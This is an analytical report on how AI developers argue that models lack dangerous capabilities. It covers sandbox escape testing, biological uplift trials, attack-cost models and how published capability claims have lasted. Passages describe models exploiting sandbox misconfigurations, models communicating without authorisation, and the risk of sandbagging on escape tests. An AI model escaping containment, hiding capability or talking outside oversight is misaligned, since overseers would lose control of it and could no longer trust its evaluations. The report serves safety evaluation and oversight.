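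Anthropic also wants partners to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim about access becomes false.

Showing that a model can't break out of a properly closed environment is much harder. Anthropic advises having the model under test try to escape before the real evaluation begins, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox (an isolated computing environment). This is a capability test, so it has the usual problems of elicitation and sandbagging. It also requires many attempts. If testers plan 1,000 runs and want to keep the upper bound on the chance of even one escape below 5%, the sampling formula calls for about 58,400 failed escape attempts first. Few testers will run that many, so testers need other layers of defence in case the sandbox fails.

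These checks work only where the developer controls what the system can reach. A customer who runs an agent on a personal computer decides which files, accounts and websites it can use, and a developer who publishes a model's weights has no control over what the model can use. In both situations, the safety case should assume that the actor has any tool that is reasonably easy to get.

### How much the restrictions are worth

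Imperfect restrictions still lower the risk. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations run with its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. So the isolation in place seems to have held against Anthropic's current models, and routine checks can catch setup errors of this kind.

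The OpenAI breach weakens this reassurance. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A closed environment that was adequate for one model needs to be tested again with a more capable one.

The companies also found many of these faults themselves and published them, which counts in their favour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Publishing failures gives outsiders a chance to check a company's next claim and gives other companies a reason to look for the same fault, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic.

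But the faults went unnoticed for months, the January case for about seven and the missing filters for eleven. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar points out that an OpenAI team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the matter. The office also asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, a question Anthropic did not answer in its first reply.

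Outsiders have few ways to find out whether an access claim has failed. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the OpenAI breach did so with the company's consent. They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Without a body like this, the public count of failed access claims depends on which companies search their records and publish what they find.

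## Trials of whether AI lets people do what they could not

In some inability arguments, the claim is that a person could not do something even with AI. Tests of the model alone cannot settle this, because the person may misunderstand a good answer or notice a bad one and correct it. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts it without.

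Most participants are novices, because experts may already be able to do much of the work. The control group can usually search the internet, which Anthropic considers the right comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. Search engines now show AI-generated answers to many questions, so researchers have to block those answers or tell the control group to avoid them. Depending on the trial, assessors score a written plan, a set of answers, or the physical product of laboratory work.

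The difference in success rates between the groups with and without AI shows how much the AI helped, while the success rate of the group with AI shows whether such people can do the task at all. If 40% of both groups succeeded, the trial would have found no uplift, but it would not be evidence that novices are incapable of the task.

### From the Nth Country Experiment to 2025

The American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested a claim of this kind long before AI. In the Nth Country Experiment, begun in 1964, it paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified information. By April 1967, after three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently judged credible.

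The first well-known AI trials, in early 2024, found little uplift. RAND had 36 experts, students and novices plan a biological attack, some with one of two AI models and some with only the internet. Plans were slightly worse with one model and slightly better with the other. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both trials are now dated, but RAND's had a flaw that is still worth checking for. Its participants used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards instead of their ability.

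Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests, reports a trial of AI models with their safeguards removed. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. Anthropic measures uplift as the ratio of each AI group's score to the control group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

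Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that the risk would stay acceptable if the group using AI scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group. A ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. No model could have reached that upper threshold in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 points.

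Opus 4 was also below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The trial's small size supports that decision. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for both the Opus and control scores. If that is the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6, which extends well past 2.8. If the margin is the uncertainty in the averages, the range is wider.

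Few companies were publishing such trials. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Large gains on paper

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, a British government institute, later reported a bigger effect on written work. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a dual-use laboratory procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Assessors scored the protocols on a ten-point rubric, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. To check the rubric, the institute had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory.

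Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but the 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, and the change in probability depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, about 34% of the AI group did. If only 1% of the internet group succeeded, about 4.5% of the AI group did. A developer could hardly argue that the actor cannot do it in the first case but might still try in the second, so the odds ratio alone is not enough to assess the claim.

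*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers were mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio. Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high.

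On three of the four test sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that the novices could have replaced them. The sample was also small relative to the number of answers, because ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice sets, switching between having AI and not having it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants in both groups had experience evaluating language models, which most novices lack.

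AI did not help on one long task, where the group without it scored 58.2% and the group with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key research paper, so participants did not need to do the searching that AI would have helped with. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from AI helping people find the right material rather than understand it.

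### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had already tested whether AI helps novices do hands-on laboratory work. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine biology task, some with ChatGPT o1 and some with only the internet. The results favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, as one would expect with ten people.

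*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers. From June to August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and attempted five tasks that modelled parts of a dual-use procedure. They received objectives and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

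Active Site registered its main measure in advance, whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The results were very different from what people had expected.

| Participants who complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

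The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

Other measures favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range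 0.74 to 2.62).

This is good evidence against very large uplift from mid-2025 models for people like these, but it does little to show that novices are incapable. Nine untrained people completed the core tasks, five of them without any AI, and more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. If a thousand such people tried under the same conditions, about fifty or sixty would complete the core tasks.

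The trial was easier in some ways than the work a real actor would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do each task separately, without using the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the trial that a novice could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole procedure.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

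Part of the explanation is that novices do not use a model to its full ability. In the text-based trial, models alone had often beaten people working with them. On one set of laboratory questions, the models alone scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. Experts write most benchmark questions and use the correct technical terms, but a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

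Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Professional researchers seem to have a similar experience. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

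The AI group's records suggest that the novices' lack of tacit knowledge does not explain the whole difference. In one of the core tasks, participants first had to choose the right materials from a supplied list, which required analysis but no manual skill. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, which made it look as though nearly all the failures came from the manual work.

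Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. By their new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the practical stage. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%.

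The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The analysis comes from SecureBio and RAND, where researchers had already argued that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier. A week earlier, for example, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) had warned biosecurity professionals against relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience. But the recount is based on what participants wrote down at the time, and Hong and colleagues had also noted that models often recommended the wrong materials.

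How long an inability claim will hold depends partly on why participants failed. Better models may do little to make up for poor manual skills, but they can stop giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect that new trials could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but no comparable trial of 2026 models has yet confirmed it.

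According to Transformer, internal studies at UK AISI found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. The institute says it aims to publish more of this work. Outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed without knowing the number of participants and the control group's results. But if the finding is right, the claim that novices with AI cannot do those tasks is false.

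Text-based trials are most useful to an inability argument when people fail them. Planning is usually a necessary step, so a group that could not produce a workable plan even with AI would probably fail in practice too. Success is inconclusive, because people who can produce a workable plan may still fail in the laboratory. A laboratory trial tests more of the real task, so success there is a more serious warning. Failure there is evidence of inability only to the extent that a real actor would face the same limits as the participants.

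### How little a null result rules out

The number of successes matters more than the number of participants. With nine completions among 153 people, two more in the AI group would have turned its slight deficit into a slight lead. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Suppose an assessor had thought beforehand that such an effect was as likely as no effect at all. The trial would miss the effect 64% of the time if it existed, and would correctly report nothing about 95% of the time if it didn't. After a null result, the probability of the effect is

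(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%

The null result alone should have moved this assessor only from 50% to 40%. The trial's detailed results provide more evidence than that, since the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure. But an assessor who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" gives the trial far too much weight.

Time limits also put participants at a disadvantage compared with real actors. Active Site gave participants at most 156 hours of sessions and did not let them study the tasks at home. The AI group grew cells about six days earlier than the internet group and got further in the other tasks, so some of its members might have finished with another month. Anthropic's participants had only two days. A real actor can continue as long as money and motivation last, and can ask other people for help, which Active Site prevented by blocking e-mail,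 messaging and posting on forums.

Trial participants have less reason to persist than a real actor. Active Site paid by the hour, plus a bonus for finishing the study, and 25 of its 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Most of the people who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were hourly staff who earned nothing extra for doing well. More importantly, a trial compares averages, while the danger comes from unusual people. An AI model that did nothing for 95% of novices but made the most talented and determined 5% much more capable could easily produce a null result in a trial of this size.

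Practice with AI could also matter. Active Site gave all participants four hours of general training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that participants just needed to use AI more, but they may have needed to use it better.

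The models in a trial are also likely to be out of date by the time its results appear. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to one of its co-authors in a post for METR (2026). Participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months and using cheaper benchmarks for models released in between. This would work only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once they have published a model's weights. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but it occupied four people for over a year. The co-author sees the main obstacle as a shortage of people who can run such trials, rather than money.

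None of this shows that the true uplift in 2025 was large. METR still treats the result as a reason to think the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and says several people lowered their estimates because of it. The trial supports a lower estimate for mid-2025 models, but not the claim that novices with AI cannot do the work.

### When graders reward plans that would fail

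Trials can also overstate uplift, especially if the outcome is a written plan. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. A rubric gives partial credit for each part that looks right, but a single wrong part can make a real attempt fail. As a rough illustration, if a plan had ten essential parts and each was right 63% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would work about 1% of the time. A ratio of 2.53 between rubric scores therefore doesn't measure the ratio between chances of success. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios" and says it kept a similar threshold to be cautious.

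AI may also make a bad plan look better. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were on average 38 words longer and more often set out as step-by-step lists, but slightly less clear. Style could not affect their main scores, which came from fixed answers, but a person grading an open-ended plan could mistake length and orderly presentation for competence. The best protection is to check some of the plans in a laboratory, as the British institute did, provided the selection includes plans from both groups and some that graders failed.

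A flaw in a plan hinders an actor less if they can notice it and go back to the model for help fixing it. Someone whose cells die will know that something went wrong, but a mistake that shows up only at the end could waste months.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a planning trial with more skilled people, testing 33 biologists with doctorates on catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The gain was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Active Site's result cannot offset this gain, because its trial deliberately excluded people like these biologists, who already have much of the practical skill that novices lack. METR expects laboratory trials with experts to be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define. For now,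 a claim that AI would not let a trained biologist do something new has to rest almost entirely on written work.

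## Actors who accept high costs

Many claims that an actor cannot do something really mean that success would take more resources than the actor can or will spend. This is true when a system succeeds at a task rarely rather than never. An assessor can misjudge the resources needed or the actor's willingness to spend them. Iraq, for instance, paid for a uranium enrichment method that the United States had dropped in favour of cheaper ones.

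### The price of one success

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The actor needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is

c / p

At $200 an attempt and a 0.2% success rate, one success costs $100,000 on average. An actor who spends that much makes 500 attempts and has a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 1,500 attempts, or $300,000. Whenever the success rate is small, a 95% chance of at least one success costs about three times the average cost of one success.

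If the price of an attempt falls tenfold, to $20, the average cost of a success falls to $10,000 and the cost of a 95% chance of at least one success falls to $30,000. A tenfold rise in the success rate has practically the same effect. A new model can bring both changes at once, which reduces the average cost to $1,000.

The same figures give an estimate of how long cost would stop an actor. Goemans and colleagues gave their technical non-expert a budget of up to $1,000, and a 95% chance of success costs $300,000, which is 300 times that. The non-expert could afford it after about 12 years if the cost halved every 18 months, or after about two and a half years if it fell tenfold every year.

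But c has to include everything an attempt requires, and AI may be the cheapest part. Suppose the actor has to spend another $1,000 to find out whether each attempt worked. One success then costs $600,000 on average, and making the AI ten times cheaper reduces this only to $510,000. Cheaper AI therefore matters most for tasks that consist almost entirely of computing and have results that are easy to check, and no amount of spending helps if p is zero.

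### What testers spend and what attackers have

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists how many attempts earlier security tests allowed at each task. The numbers range from 3 for the Cybench benchmark to 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the example above, 30 attempts would cost $6,000, and there would be a 94% chance that all of them would fail.

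A record with no successes is weak evidence that a success would be expensive. After n failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. If each attempt costs c, the lower bound on the average cost of a success is therefore about c × n / 3, or one third of what the testers spent. Testers who spend $6,000 without a success can conclude only that a success costs at least about $2,000 on average. To support a figure of $100,000 this way, they would have to spend about $300,000. Testing the steps of a task separately can be much cheaper, if the task allows it.

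Some attackers have far more than $300,000. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings attackers over a billion dollars a year. Many groups share that income and have other expenses, but a successful one could probably afford 1,500 attempts at $200 each. The sum is trivial for states. In 1996 a group of cryptographers considered what an intelligence agency could do with a $300 million code-breaking machine, and noted that the machine would cost less than the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to salvage a single Russian submarine.

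An actor can also spend money to raise the success rate instead of buying more attempts. Wei and colleagues gave a security agent a computing budget of eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36. With no help from a stronger model or outside experts, its success rate on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to above 81%.

The starting figure is for a single attempt at each exercise, while the improved one could include repeated attempts, so part of the gain comes from retrying. The model was an older open one, and the 36 exercises came from InterCode-CTF, the set written for high-school students. The result therefore doesn't show whether $36 would make a difference to a serious attack, but it does show that an assessor who tests an unmodified agent may be measuring performance that an attacker could improve for about that much. AISI's experiments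 with larger token budgets suggest the same about newer models.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts an exercise as solved at a given dollar budget only if the agent stayed within it, and finds that success on offensive tasks climbs steadily with spending. On defensive investigations, the strongest models were close to their best after about 20 tool calls. AISI recommends this kind of reporting over a range of budgets.

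### RSA-129: 40 quadrillion years

Cryptography is a good place to check claims about how hard an attack is, because most ciphers can be broken in principle and their designers say openly how much effort that should take. Some of these claims have also been tested publicly.

RSA is an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Martin Gardner presented it in his August 1977 Scientific American column, along with its inventors' offer of $100 to anyone who could read an encrypted message. Ronald Rivest, one of the three inventors, estimated that splitting a number of this kind would take 40 quadrillion years. Cook points out in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article* that the estimate was for the product of two 63-digit primes, while the challenge used a larger number with 129 digits, which became known as RSA-129.

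Volunteers solved the challenge on 2 April 1994. Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who organised the work, report in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* that about 600 people contributed spare time on 1,600 machines for just under 220 days.

A miscounted zero may explain a small part of the error. Atkins and colleagues suspected this when they could not reproduce the 1977 figure and Rivest did not remember how he had reached it. The corrected estimate would be 4 quadrillion years, still far longer than seven months.

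Rivest's estimate left a generous margin for better hardware but none for better methods. He had assumed a machine so fast that in 1994 it still stretched the imagination, as Atkins and colleagues put it, although Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* describes the estimate as based on the technology of the day. Atkins and colleagues calculated that mathematical progress since 1977 would have cut the job to about two months on that machine. Rivest had said that his estimate applied to the best method then known, but the inventors left out that condition when they concluded that nobody would ever recover the message.

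Atkins and colleagues were more careful about the longer keys in common use at the time. They wrote that these were vulnerable to any organisation prepared to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months. A reader could compare that estimate with a particular adversary's budget, which a claim of "never" does not allow.

### DES: a $30 million estimate and a $250,000 machine

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, became the US government's cipher for unclassified information in 1977. Twenty years later, officials argued to Congress that police needed guaranteed access to encryption keys because breaking the encryption was impractical.

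Litt (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Robert S. Litt*, presented the Justice Department's case to a House subcommittee in March 1997. The National Security Agency (NSA) estimated that decrypting one DES message would take an average of a year and 87 days on a $30 million supercomputer. In a closed hearing that June, the director of the FBI testified that the bureau lacked both the technology and the computing power. Litt (1998), in *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, told the Senate in March 1998 that treating this as a mere shortage of resources was "simply unworkable", since decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 computers four months.

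Four months after that testimony, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, won a public DES-breaking contest in 56 hours with a machine it had built in less than a year for under $250,000. EFF was a little lucky. At the speed it reports, the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys, and an average search would have taken nearly five days. Even so, EFF needed less than a hundredth of the money in the NSA's estimate and about a hundredth of the time.

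EFF's *Overview* explains that the officials had based their figures on general-purpose computers, which are badly suited to the job. EFF built a machine that did nothing else. The idea was not new, since a researcher had published a detailed design for a million-dollar version in 1993. In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, had also published estimates for several budgets:

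| Attacker's budget | Average time to break one DES key |
| --- | --- |
| $10,000 | A year and a half |
| $300,000 | 19 days with off-the-shelf parts, 3 hours with custom ones |
| $10 million | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | 12 seconds |

EFF's result fell between the two figures for $300,000. The officials therefore had a much better estimate available more than a year before they testified. EFF concluded that the officials were either lying or incompetent. EFF was not neutral, because it was campaigning against their policy, but the officials also had an interest in a high price, which supported their case for access to keys.

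However, Litt's 1997 claim was narrower than "nobody can break DES". He was talking about police forces that intercepted over two million communications a year under court orders and might need an answer within hours in a kidnapping. At five days per message, decrypting two million messages a year would take more than 25,000 machines like EFF's and cost over $6 billion. At Blaze and colleagues' figure of $38 a key, which assumes mass-produced custom parts, the cost falls to $76 million. The claim about bulk decryption was therefore at least arguable in 1998, but the claim about the price of a single message was wrong by a factor of thousands.

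### When a discovery changes the price

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys about 14 bits longer than attacks at the time required, to keep encrypted data secure for 20 years. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so 14 bits multiply it by about 16,000. This margin covers cheaper computing but not a mathematical shortcut. They assumed that no shortcuts existed, and added that cryptographers would call this "a rash assumption".

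AI systems have begun to find shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

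The two companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods based on different mathematics. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They name no algorithms and give no cost for an attack, so their statement does not show that anyone can now afford one.

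The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so earlier estimates of the cost of breaking the affected cryptography applied only to attackers who did not know about them. The assurance that there is no immediate threat is also partly a claim that nobody else can exploit the weaknesses, and outsiders can't check it while the details remain secret. Secrecy is sensible here, but it protects the public only until somebody else makes the same discovery. The companies seem to expect this could happen fairly soon. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they have moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

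### Costs that money does not cover

Spending more speeds up a task only if several people or machines can share the work. A search for a cipher key can be divided almost perfectly, so doubling the hardware halves the time. But if each attempt takes a week and depends on the result of the last, 1,500 attempts take 29 years, whatever the budget. An actor can also save money by waiting. Blaze and colleagues expected that an attacker with $10,000, who needed a year and a half to find a key in 1996, would need less than a week ten years later.

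Repeated failure does an attacker little harm when nobody else notices it. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can copy and practise on privately from live systems that record earlier attempts and may lock the attacker out. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying after a thousand failures, but a live system may shut the attacker out after the first, so the attacker has to become good enough beforehand.

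The cost model can include this risk. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability r of ending the whole effort, through arrest, a serious injury or the loss of something irreplaceable. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + r(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and each failure carries a 1% risk of arrest, even an actor with unlimited money has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before being arrested. If the risk of arrest is 0.1%, the chance of success rises to 67%. A small risk of arrest can therefore limit an actor far more than the price of an attempt.

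This limit is weaker for a group that accepts losses. If ten members work separately, each until success or capture, and the capture of one does not expose the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. That figure is too high for most groups, because a captured member may lead the police to the rest, and a group that loses its most skilled people will probably succeed less often, since much of their skill is tacit. But an assessor who would stop after the first arrest should not assume that the group would too, since that would be another case of mirror-imaging.

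The need for secrecy can make an attack more expensive, because the relevant price is then that of the cheapest method nobody would notice. The RSA-129 team advertised for volunteers on public mailing lists and newsgroups, which a spy could not have done. When EFF announced its machine, Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, said that a vast internet collaboration is impossible to hide, so nobody could use one against real secret messages, whereas a single machine in a room can be hidden.

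An inability argument can reasonably count the risk of arrest by ordinary police, because policing is part of the world the actor lives in. But the assessor needs evidence of how often police catch people doing this particular thing, since policing did not stop Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks. If the risk comes from the developer's own monitoring, that monitoring is a safeguard, and the argument is about control rather than inability.

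### Few can, or none can

A high price still makes people safer because fewer actors can pay it. In Blaze and colleagues' table, an attacker with $10,000 can read one DES message every year and a half, which is useless for most purposes, while one with $10 million can read ten an hour. In 1996 it was therefore true, and worth knowing, that few attackers could break DES quickly, even though it was breakable. The actors who can afford a very high price are mostly states and large organisations, which often have their own experts, so an AI system may add less to their abilities than to a novice's.

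The main worry about AI and hacking is that hacking is getting cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an August open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Their reason was that AI makes sophisticated skills cheaper and easier to get, so their warning is about the number of attackers.

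The claim that "few can" do something means little without numbers. Atkins and colleagues named a budget and a waiting time. A developer could add the chance of success and the date of the prices, as in "At December 2026 prices, an actor with $1,000 and one month has less than a 1% chance of doing this." This claim can be tested, but to show it from failed runs alone, with a 95% upper bound, the developer would need about 300 runs for every attempt the actor could afford, at a total cost of around $300,000. The developer would also have to recheck the claim whenever prices fell or a better method appeared.

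The number of people who might try also matters. In the example of $200 attempts, someone with $1,000 can make five and has about a 1% chance of success. If a thousand such people tried independently, about ten would succeed. At least one success would be almost certain, even though each person would probably fail.

The high cost may also apply only to the first success. EFF published the complete design of its machine in a book so that others could build one without repeating the research. Its executive director at the time predicted that within five years a teenager might build one for a school science fair. If the first actor produces software or a set of instructions, others can copy it for almost nothing, and a claim that few actors can succeed may become false without any change in the AI system. The claim is more durable when every success requires repeating the expensive work.

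The acceptable number of capable actors depends on the harm. A bank can tolerate a handful of criminals being able to commit a certain fraud because it can absorb the losses. But if one successful attack could kill thousands of people, a developer who has shown that only a few groups could carry it out still needs either safeguards that would stop those groups or evidence that the AI system gives them little they do not already have.

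## Published inability claims and how long they lasted

AI developers publish dated statements about what their models cannot do, so anyone can check how long these claims last. The pattern has been much the same in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. A company first reports that its best model lacks a dangerous ability. Often less than a year later, it says it cannot rule out that ability in a newer model, and from then on it relies on safeguards.

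### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 was able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Its safety policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model with that ability. Anthropic had judged every earlier model to be clearly below this threshold. It did not conclude that Opus 4 was above it, but applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, kept the lighter ASL-2 protections and still had them in February 2026.

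In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution.

By August 2026, OpenAI was already concerned about the next level up, which it calls Critical. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A headline in X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) says Astra crossed the threshold, but the text below it mentions only significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. Both versions justify the same precautions, but only the headline's would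 mean that "Astra cannot do this" was false. Axios' version means that OpenAI's tests could not establish that claim.

Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its critical capability levels so it can start preparing while the inability claim still holds. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The alert levels are the kind of safety margin that Clymer and colleagues proposed. They give useful warning unless the next model jumps from below the alert level to above the critical one.

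These changes don't show that the earlier claims were false, because each change concerned a different model. The precautions of 2025 may even have come before they were needed. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no uplift on its main measure, though it was too small to exclude a substantial effect. Still, OpenAI's claim that its best product was below High in biology lasted only three months.

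### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims with access to unpublished material, so its reviews are the best outside check on them. The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of sabotage by the models of summer 2025 acting on their own at very low but not fully negligible. METR had access to the unredacted report and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds.

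Anthropic's first full Risk Report, in February 2026, also covered automated research and development. The concern is that AI could speed up research, especially AI research, so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations or produces dangerous systems before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, though very good at long software tasks, was far from able to fully automate research. The company's autonomy tests could no longer support that claim, since models had already reached the top of most of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

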